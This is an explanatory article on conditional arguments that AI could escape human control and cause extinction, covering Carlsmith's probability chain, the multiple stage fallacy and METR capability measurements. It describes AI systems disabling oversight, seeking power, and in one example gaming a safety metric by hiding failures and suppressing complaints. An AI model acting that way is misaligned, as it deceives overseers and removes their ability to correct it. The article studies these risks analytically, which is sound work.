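# Conditional premises in arguments that AI could escape human control and cause extinction

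## The argument and its terms

Some researchers argue that advances in artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces this worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of the field. The report, which was guided by more than 100 experts, records deep disagreement. Some experts find extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

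Many of the arguments for the worry are conditional, meaning that they begin with an "if". One family of them runs through the economy. If AI becomes able to do most of the work that people now do for pay, and does it for less than people cost, then AI will replace people, humanity will lose control of its future, and in the end people may not survive. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

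1. Capability premise: AI will become able to do most economically valuable work, mental and physical.
2. Cost premise: AI will do that work at or below the cost of human labour.
3. Replacement step: if AI is both capable enough and cheap enough, it will in fact take over most economic activity.
4. Control step: if AI does most of the work, people will lose control of their future.
5. Extinction step: if people have lost control, they will die out or something will kill them.

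The capability premise and the cost premise are claims about a technology. The rest of the argument concerns what firms, governments and AI systems would do once that technology exists. Laboratory results alone cannot settle that, so even if a developer proved the capability premise, it would remain unclear who would stay in control.

This five-step form is a reconstruction. It combines claims that different authors make separately, with different emphases and often different conclusions, so it is not the stated position of any one of them.

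### Where the steps come from

The closest published form of the argument is a passage of about a page in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, a chapter by Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. They observe that human attempts to shape the world are currently the only goal-directed process influencing the future. Automated decision-making would change that, and people could lose some or all of their control. They write that this worry rests on two assumptions. The first is that AI will become so capable that it will be "not only possible but desirable" to automate a majority of the tasks in the economy, from managing critical infrastructure to running corporations. The second is that people may not understand these systems well enough to be sure that they are fully aligned with what their operators want.

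The cost premise is part of what "desirable" means here. A company usually has no reason to automate a task if the machine would cost more than the employee. Desirability is wider than price, since a buyer might pay extra for speed or accuracy, and an army might pay almost anything for an advantage. The cost premise covers the part of desirability that an outsider can check, by comparing the price of the machine's work with a wage. Most of the evidence that Whittlestone and Clarke offer concerns what is possible. The language model GPT-3 could do many tasks without specific training for them, and larger models kept improving. Their evidence for desirability is mainly the commercial products that quickly followed and the pressure of competition.

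Their assumption about alignment is not numbered separately among the five steps, but the control and extinction steps both depend on it. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its operators or the people it affects want. Whittlestone and Clarke think this assumption is better supported than the one about automation, because developers train AI systems by a kind of trial and error, searching for a model that scores well on some objective without necessarily knowing how it produces its behaviour. In their example, a police force adopts AI systems to make a community safer, but the systems turn out to raise the *reported* sense of safety by driving down complaints and hiding information about failures. If people discover such a fault only after the systems have become integral to running society, correcting it may be very difficult or even impossible. The passage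 ends with this loss of control and does not go on to extinction.

*List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, includes an argument with nearly the same structure. In this argument, AI systems become much more competent than people, so people hand most decisions to them. The systems can also take decisions that nobody handed over, because they are better at manipulating situations. Humans then lose control of the future, and there is a high chance that the future will be bad by human values. This version does not involve price, and its conclusion of a bad future is weaker than extinction. The entry includes the objection that owning software far superior to themselves has not generally disempowered people, even where the software makes many "decisions" in the course of doing what they want. This seems right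 about software so far, but how far it applies to future systems depends on whether they go on doing what their owners want, which is the alignment assumption again.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a way AI could threaten people's survival. AI capability leads to widespread use, which pushes people out of economically viable jobs, and without jobs they cannot afford what they need to live. This path does not require any AI system to intend to kill anyone.

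The claim that AI will be cheaper than people and the claim that it will cause extinction can also belong to rival doctrines. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "replacement doctrine", on which AI takes over some or most human tasks and does them faster, more cheaply and at greater scale, while the existing economic and geopolitical order stays recognisable. It distinguishes this from an "extinction doctrine", on which humanity loses control of AI far more intelligent than people. In some versions, humanity cedes control gradually as AI replaces people in economic, political and social roles. Someone who holds the replacement doctrine therefore accepts much of the first three steps of the five-step argument but none of the last two. The argument is meant to persuade that person to adopt the extinction doctrine instead.

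### Loss of control, disempowerment, existential catastrophe and extinction

These four terms overlap in ordinary use, and the argument can look stronger than it is when a writer slides between them.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. General-purpose systems are those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. They distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by disabling oversight. In the passive form, people come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. The chapter on loss of control by Bengio and colleagues deals with active cases, whereas the economic argument relies mostly on passive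 ones. For the control step, loss of control therefore means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that shape their future, however that came about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that sufficient disruption could cause humans to lose control without AI gaining it.

The field has no settled definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in circulation and found that even the two with the broadest backing differ. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a condition with no clear way back, while the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. They propose a scale with three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm and are relatively easy to contain,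 "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain with more difficulty, and "strict" loss of control covers the most severe and permanent events, such as human extinction. That scale may suit emergency planners, but it does not suit the present argument, because if strict loss of control already includes extinction, the step from loss of control to extinction becomes true by definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes the two. It states that even where regaining control is impossible, the outcome will not always be extinction, and may instead be a dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity.

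Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses the ability to determine its own future, whether or not people survive. Loss of control can be temporary, since people might lose control of AI systems for ten years and then regain it after terrible losses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes disempowered people as unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. It distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people may struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy on paper.

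In the extinction step, extinction means that no human being remains alive. Philosophers usually define it more carefully. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will eventually die out, if only because of the universe's heat death, so the concern is *premature* extinction. She also notes that if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species, or gave way to other beings with comparable intelligence and sentience, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

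Existential catastrophe is the widest of these terms in that it does not require anyone to die. The usual definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently ruin most of its chances of a good future. An existential catastrophe is the threatened event itself. Greaves suggests using premature extinction as a benchmark and counting any event that is about as bad. Her examples include a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery, and a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation.

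An imagined case shows how the terms differ. Suppose AI systems run the farms, power stations, courts and ministries. Everybody has enough to eat and a warm home, but no human choice changes anything important, now or later. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in a position like this to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". These people have lost control, and because the condition lasts, they are also disempowered. They are not extinct, though, and might live this way for a million years.

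If people lose control of AI but survive, whether they have suffered an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. If it means a loss of humanity's potential, they probably have. Kulveit and colleagues take that view even of relative disempowerment, arguing that an economy that no longer serves goals people choose would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if quality of life did not fall below today's. If the definition is based on total welfare, a large and comfortable population might not have suffered one. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) leaves room for dispute by treating the claim that the permanent, unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise, the last of six. Under either definition, a person can accept the control step and reject the extinction step without contradiction.

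### Able, cheaper, in use

The economic steps also need to be separated. A system may be able to do a task but cost more than a person, and even if it costs less, it may not be used.

Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems achieved gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Competing in the Olympiad is not a job, so there is no wage to compare with the price of the system. The result supports the capability premise for one kind of reasoning but has no bearing on the other steps of the argument.

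The effect of cost is easier to see where AI is not the best performer. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems cannot always match the best humans at making stories, songs and pictures, but that people have widely adopted them anyway because they are cost-efficient and can tailor the product to each user. The paper gives no prices, so it does not measure the cost advantage. Still, the observation suggests that AI can compete with people without surpassing them, as long as buyers will accept somewhat worse work for much less money.

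Evidence of actual use has to come from markets. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, according to research that Bengio and colleagues summarise. One study of a single online platform found that four months after the release, writing jobs were down by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. This suggests that some clients had begun to use the chatbot instead of a writer. Over the same period, demand for machine-learning programmers rose, by 24% in one study, and national studies in Denmark and the United States found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Replacement in one part of the labour market is evidence for the replacement step, but it falls far short of "most economic activity".

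Published figures often blur these distinctions. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are "exposed" to general-purpose AI. "Exposed" means that AI could technically perform *or complement* tasks in those jobs, so the estimate doesn't measure cost or use, and some of the exposure may come from AI helping workers. They also trace much of the disagreement among economists to whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable tasks "more cost-effectively than humans". That phrase combines the capability premise with the cost premise, and an economist might accept one but doubt the other.

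### Why the economy enters the argument

An AI system could in principle escape human control while nearly everyone still had a job, but premises about wages and prices help explain why people would hand control to AI and why they would struggle to take it back. Bengio and colleagues hold that loss of control would require AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The economic premises bear mainly on opportunity, because they explain why people would hand over work, and with it access and permissions, without being forced to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies replacing managers with AI decision-makers because any company that refuses falls behind at once, although nobody sets out to surrender authority. Once companies must compete with AI-run operations, they need still more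 AI to keep up, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and switching the systems off comes to resemble switching off a power grid. Whittlestone and Clarke describe a gradual version in which people do not quite realise that they are losing control until society depends almost entirely on AI. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, goes further and treats mass unemployment as the most visible part of a general loss of human power. If people have this motive to hand over work and then come to depend on AI, a mistake about what AI systems will do becomes much harder to correct, because the people who would have to correct it can no longer stop using the systems without serious harm to themselves.

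## How a chain of conditional premises works

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The five-step argument is valid, since anyone who grants all five steps has to grant extinction. But validity alone gives no reason to believe any of the steps, and most of the dispute about AI and extinction is over soundness.

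People often leave out premises they rely on. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a set of language models to extract arguments about the risks of AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The typical argument had five premises, and 76% of the 1,943 conclusions they found rested on at least one unstated premise. In the five-step argument, the premise about alignment is unstated, so someone who rejects the control step may really be rejecting the alignment premise.

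### What an "if" commits people to

In a conditional statement, logicians call the "if" part the antecedent (A) and the "then" part the consequent (C). A person can accept "if A then C" without believing A. For example, an engineer who has just inspected a dam and found nothing wrong with it can say that the village below will flood if the dam breaks, without predicting a flood. Similarly, a person can agree that cheap and capable AI would probably end in catastrophe while thinking that nobody will ever build it, so it would be a mistake to count that person among those who expect a catastrophe.

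Denying A does not refute C either. Even if the dam holds, heavy rain may still flood the village. Similarly, if someone showed that AI will always cost too much to replace most workers, that would rule out this route to extinction but not other ways AI might cause it. However, anyone who accepts the conditional and is sure that C is false has to reject A. So an economist who grants the replacement, control and extinction steps and is certain that humanity will survive must deny that AI will become both capable and cheap enough.

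A premise of the form "if A then C" can be judged by how likely C is, assuming A is true. This is the conditional probability of C given A, written P(C|A), and it can be low even when A is very unlikely. This measure is more helpful here than the reading in introductory logic textbooks, which usually treat "if A then C" as true whenever A is false. On the textbook reading, someone who thinks cheap AI workers are impossible would have to accept that if such workers arrive, everybody will live forever.

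A chain can fail when its steps are only probable. Penguins are birds, and most birds fly, but penguins do not. Similarly, even if replacement would probably lead to a loss of control, and a loss of control would probably lead to extinction, it does not follow that replacement would probably lead to extinction. A reader might find the extinction step plausible because they imagine AI systems seizing control by force. In the economic argument, people mostly lose control by coming to depend on AI, so the extinction step has to be plausible for that kind of loss. Each step therefore needs a probability that assumes all the earlier steps, including how they came about.

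### From a conditional to a total

Even a firm view of P(C|A) does not settle how likely C is. For that, one also needs the chance of A and the chance of C without A:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A)

Let A be the claim that AI becomes both able to do most work and cheap enough to be worth using. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives A a 40% chance of being true, and puts the chance of human extinction at 20% if A is true and 3% if A is false. The case where A is true contributes 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, and the case where A is false contributes 0.6 × 0.03, or 1.8%, so the total chance of extinction is 9.8%.

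Suppose that new evidence about costs persuades this person to lower their estimate of the chance of A to 10%. The first term falls to 2%, but the second rises to 2.7% because a future without A is now more likely. The total is 4.7%. The chance of A has fallen by three quarters, but the chance of extinction has fallen by only about half. Even if A were impossible, the total would be 3%.

With these numbers, lowering the chance of A by ten percentage points lowers the total by 1.7 points, a tenth of the gap between 20% and 3%. Evidence about A would not change the total if extinction were equally likely with or without A, while the total would fall in proportion to the chance of A if extinction were impossible without it. The reassurance a sceptic can draw from doubts about cheap AI therefore depends on P(C|not A), which is above zero if, for instance, an AI system could escape control while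 most people still had jobs.

Making A more demanding makes the conditional more plausible but A less probable. Suppose the same person considers a version in which AI is capable and cheap and also runs most companies, armies and ministries. They might give this only a 10% chance but put extinction at 50% if it happens. That leaves a 30% chance that AI is capable and cheap but does not run these institutions. To stay consistent with their earlier answers, they have to put extinction at 10% in that case. The total is still 9.8%, because rewording the antecedent does not change the chance of extinction, but the antecedent now accounts for only 5 of those percentage points instead of 8. At the extreme, an antecedent such as "AI systems kill everybody" makes the conditional certain but useless, because it already assumes the conclusion.

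A writer can defend "if A, then B" using a strong reading of A, then defend A using a weak one, without noticing the switch. For example, "AI can do most work" might mean that AI systems pass tests on samples of most kinds of work or, on a stronger reading, that a hospital could run for a year with no staff. The stronger reading gives much better support to the claim that people would lose control, but most of the available evidence is likely to concern the weaker one.

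### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put a probability on every step of a chain about what he calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly well what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith asks whether, by 2070, such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power in ways nobody intended.

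Carlsmith (2023) later published a second set of answers to the same questions in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* These came from superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) recruited by the company Good Judgment. In the table below, each percentage assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
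|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
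| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | about 5% | about 0.2% |
| Overall probability reported | about 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the probabilities in Carlsmith's column in order gives running totals of 65%, 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%. Most of the reduction comes from the premises about alignment and disempowerment. He was unsure how hard it would be to make systems safe *in practice*, because training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot and ordinary testing should reveal many problems before deployment. On disempowerment, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from ending human power. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

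Carlsmith's first premise is much weaker than the capability and cost premises of the economic argument. It requires only that people could build, at a feasible cost, systems that beat the best humans at *some* powerful tasks. The systems don't have to beat humans at most paid work or cost less than an employee. A system that cost a government a thousand times an officer's salary could satisfy the premise if the government could afford it. Someone could accept this premise and reject the cost premise, so Carlsmith's 65% is not an estimate that AI will cheaply replace most labour.

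Carlsmith presented the 5% as a rough estimate. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

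### Why the superforecasters' medians do not multiply to 1%

The superforecasters were more willing than Carlsmith to grant the first three premises, but they disagreed with him about what would happen after deployment. Multiplying their medians gives a chance of about 10% that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage, compared with nearly 14% on Carlsmith's figures. For the disempowerment of humanity, the products are 0.5% for the superforecasters and 5.4% for Carlsmith. Comparing only the overall figures would hide that the disagreement is mostly about whether people could contain a serious failure, and much less about whether the technology will arrive.

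The last premise widens the gap further, but Carlsmith considers it largely a question of ethics. Forecasters have no special authority on whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, so his reluctance to defer to their 40% seems reasonable. He did not change his view much on the other premises either, because the written arguments had not persuaded him and superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future. He said, however, that their answers had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own.

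The superforecasters' answers are also puzzling because their overall figure was 1%, roughly five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The medians for the five premises after the first multiply to under 0.3%, and including the first brings the product down to about 0.2%.

This does not have to be a mistake, because the median of a set of products is generally not the product of the medians. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of two premises. The first gives them 5% and 80%, the second gives them 80% and 5%, and the third gives both 5%. Multiplying each forecaster's estimates gives totals of 4%, 4% and 0.25%, so the median total is 4%. But the median for each premise is 5%, and multiplying those medians gives 0.25%. The results differ because the first two forecasters each doubt only one premise, and not the same one, while the medians are low for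 both premises.

Carlsmith reports the gap without explaining it, so it is unclear how much of it comes from this effect. Some forecasters may also have judged the whole chain directly and arrived at a higher number than their separate answers implied. To check for this, the survey included a question about whether the product of their separate answers differed from the probability they would have given the outcome directly.

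The superforecasters' answers to some supplementary questions also suggest that wording matters. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if AGI arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The product is 2.4%. The later deadline could account for much of the difference from 1%, but it would be unwise to treat either figure as their definitive estimate of the danger.

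### The multiple stage fallacy

Some critics think the method itself produces low probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a "multiple stage fallacy" in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and gets a very small number. He thinks people can make almost any outcome look unlikely this way, including outcomes that later happen.

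His main example, described in the Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which makes at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Two more at 50% each would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 75%. The entry allows that a low figure in August might have been reasonable. The more likely error was Silver's belief about what he *would* think if Trump had already passed four stages.

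Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky on the mistakes people make when they estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of several stages. They use absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones, and even people who know to use conditional probabilities find it hard to adjust enough when they only imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so listing more stages lowers the final estimate, which may tempt a sceptic to add stages.

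Multiplying absolute probabilities can understate the chance that several steps all happen when one hidden factor affects them. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies are bad at restraining AI, and that each of three dangerous steps has an 80% chance if they are bad at it and a 20% chance if they are good at it. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct chance that all three happen is 26%. Once the first step has happened, it is more likely that governments and companies are bad at restraint, so the chance of the second step rises to 68%. If the second also happens, the chance of the third rises to about 76%.

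Correlation between steps is a reason to think harder about the later probabilities, but it does not always raise them. A disaster costing a trillion dollars would be evidence that restraint had failed, but it might also frighten governments into acting. Carlsmith allows for both effects when he judges that things would look "dire" by that point, although the world might still "get its act together".

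Nate Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ. For six steps that is about 1.5%, and for the three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix it is 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

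Soares put the three steps at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His six-step version gave about 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had not escaped the bias himself. The drop is small compared with the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's three steps (65%, 35% and 20%) multiply to about 5%, the same as his six, although he deliberately kept the versions consistent. On this evidence, the number of steps explains little of the difference between the two men's estimates. They disagree about how hard alignment is and how easily a single system could overpower everyone else.

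Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The product is then exactly the probability that all the steps happen. Each necessary step that is less than certain lowers the total, and the total can't exceed the probability of the least likely step, however correlated the steps are. Splitting one step into two should not lower the total further, because the two new probabilities should multiply to the old one. If they don't, the person has either noticed a requirement they had missed or become inconsistent. Carlsmith adds that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he rejected the idea that people should simply stop breaking claims into parts.

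Kaufman also defends the practice. Yudkowsky had ridiculed his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote to the original post had explained. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprising events and then reason as if one had seen them, which he thought was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of people who complete each step towards a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure. The comparison only partly supports his case, because a business can count its customers at every step, while nobody has counts for the steps that lead to extinction.

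### Which side needs everything to go right

Soares also objected to how Carlsmith framed the question. Carlsmith treats catastrophe as conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen for it to occur. This makes survival disjunctive, meaning that the failure of any one premise would be enough to save humanity. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right.

He gives an example with made-up figures. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), if alignment is fairly easy (75%), and if researchers take the problem seriously and competently (60%). The chance of survival is then only 22.5%. Someone who feels modest and careful in assigning these numbers ends up far more pessimistic than someone who feels equally modest about Carlsmith's six premises.

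The number of developers gives this view some support. If ten companies each had a 95% chance of never releasing a dangerous system, and their chances were independent, the chance that all ten would succeed would be only about 60%. People who picture a single company and a single system can easily miss this. However, the companies share techniques and regulators, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. One dangerous release also does not amount to the end of human control.

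Carlsmith replied that some arguments are more conjunctive than others. The prediction that a shark will eat someone while lightning strikes them, just after they win the lottery, requires three separate unlikely events, so multiplying their probabilities is right. Other claims depend on one underlying cause, which should itself be a premise. In Silver's case, that might have been whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith also noted that the three conditions in Soares's example are not strictly necessary, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He doubted that his own six premises left out most of the danger, because almost any story of catastrophe through power-seeking AI involves enormous damage and the loss of human power.

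*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that the same bias can work in the other direction when an argument lists many alternatives. If ten mutually exclusive routes to disaster each have a 1% chance, the true total is 10%. Someone who gives each route 5% because that seems modest will arrive at 50%.

In the economic argument, extinction through cheap AI labour requires several things to happen in turn, so it is appropriate to multiply their conditional probabilities. But AI could also cause extinction in other ways. The formula for total probability accommodates both, with the chain in the first term and all the other routes in P(C|not A). A critic who says that the danger is disjunctive is making a claim about the size of the second term, and has to defend it by describing the other routes.

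### Whether such probabilities have any basis

A more basic objection is that nobody knows enough to supply these numbers. This objection reached a wider audience in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew public attention to "p(doom)", the insiders' term for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes people's alarm at learning that AI researchers routinely discuss odds of 10%, 20% or more.

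Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded by republishing a 2024 essay. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that a forecaster needs some way to justify a probability to a sceptic. One way is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but human extinction through AI has no comparable set of cases. Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can in part for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves subjective judgement, and they hold that governments should not impose costly restrictions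 on that basis.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws the same contrast with John Graunt, who in 1662 worked out from parish records that about 36 in 100 children born in London died before age six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his sums. AI researchers' answers do not look like the results of a shared calculation. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the middle half of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment between 1% and 25%. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That may be too strong, since few of those answers imply that the danger is negligible, but the spread is far too wide for any one figure to be authoritative.

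Extinction forecasts are also unusually hard to check. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, which is to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. But if everyone dies, nobody will be left to check the forecast. And if humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance already expected that outcome.

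Carlsmith had partly answered this when he first published his numbers. He agreed that his premises were too imprecise for real forecasting and asked readers to treat the figures as tentative. But he thought a phrase like "significant risk" was worse, because two people can agree on it while one means 1% and the other 50%. He also argued that people's actions are often bets on the future, whether or not they state any odds. A government that ignores the danger has in effect judged it to be small, and it has no better record of past cases to support that judgement.

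This reply seems right. The lack of a basis counts against confident low figures as much as against high ones, and it is no reason to put the probability at zero. But the reply doesn't justify any particular number. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% is too wide to decide whether to adopt a policy that would be worthwhile at 40% and wasteful at 1%. The two sides are also closer than the titles of their essays suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as research, or as a help to companies and other private decision-makers, and Carlsmith's stated purpose was to make disagreements easier to discuss.

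Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, an attempt to get around the problem of checking forecasts. AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe losses on that scale and score the forecasts. According to Harford, the same forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. A good record on the smaller disasters would be some reason to take the forecasts of larger ones seriously, though a weak one if the largest disasters have different causes.

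The objection also applies to some steps of the economic argument more than others. Nobody has data on what follows when humanity loses control of its future, but researchers can measure which tasks AI systems complete and what the systems cost to run, and can repeat those measurements every few months. A forecaster whose predictions of these results are wrong will find out in time to revise the rest of the chain.

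## Whether AI can do most economic work

Researchers can test the capability premise by giving AI systems work that people do for pay and checking the results. But people who agree on the results can still disagree about whether AI is close to doing "most work", because the phrase might refer to tasks, working hours, whole jobs or the value of what people produce.

### What counts as most work

The table below gives invented figures for an architect in a small practice who works 40 hours a week. The last column shows the share of the client's fee that pays for each task.

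| Task | Hours a week | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing plans and renderings | 14 | 25% |
| Writing specifications and permit applications | 8 | 15% |
| Emails, scheduling and invoices | 6 | 5% |
| Checking that designs are safe | 4 | 20% |
| Meeting clients and settling what they want | 4 | 20% |
| Visiting building sites | 4 | 15% |

Whether an AI system can do "most" of the architect's work depends on the definition. Suppose it can do the top three tasks as well as the architect. These are half of the tasks and take 70% of the hours, but they account for only 45% of the value. The system also can't do the job, since a client could not hire it in place of an architect. If the premise covers only work that people can do remotely, the site visits don't count, and the three tasks account for 53% of the remaining value.

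The answer also depends on how reliable the system must be. If it gets one permit application in five wrong and the practice can't accept that, its share falls to 50% of the hours and 30% of the value. The architect could still correct its drafts, but a person would then be doing part of the task. Small error rates also add up over a working day. A system that gets each task right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 20 tasks without a mistake, if the mistakes are independent. At 99.9% per task, the chance is 98%.

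### How long a task AI systems can finish

The research organisation METR measures the ability of AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. If a system has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system itself usually works several times faster than the person.

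The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, begins with people. For most of its tasks, of which there are more than a hundred, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary average. Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve relating the system's success rate to the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so it can take this form:

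P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, meaning the task length at which the system's chance of success is 50%, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%. For example, if b is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour and a 99% horizon of less than two and a half minutes.

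METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% horizon, because measuring that would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. If they do, an employer who needs work to be right 99% of the time will eventually be able to use AI for it, but later than the 50% horizon suggests.

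A 50% success rate can include tasks that a system always completes and tasks that it always fails. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again and keeping the best attempt would therefore help with only about a third of these tasks.

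*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have grown faster since 2024. It reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for o3, another OpenAI model. In May 2026 METR published an estimate of 16 hours or more for the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. On the same day it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

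The likely reason is that METR has too few long tasks. To estimate a system's 50% horizon, it needs tasks that the system completes about half the time. The tasks in the original set took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Once a system can do most of the longest ones, the fitted curve of its success rate crosses 50% at a task length beyond the data, and different results on a few tasks can change the estimate a lot.

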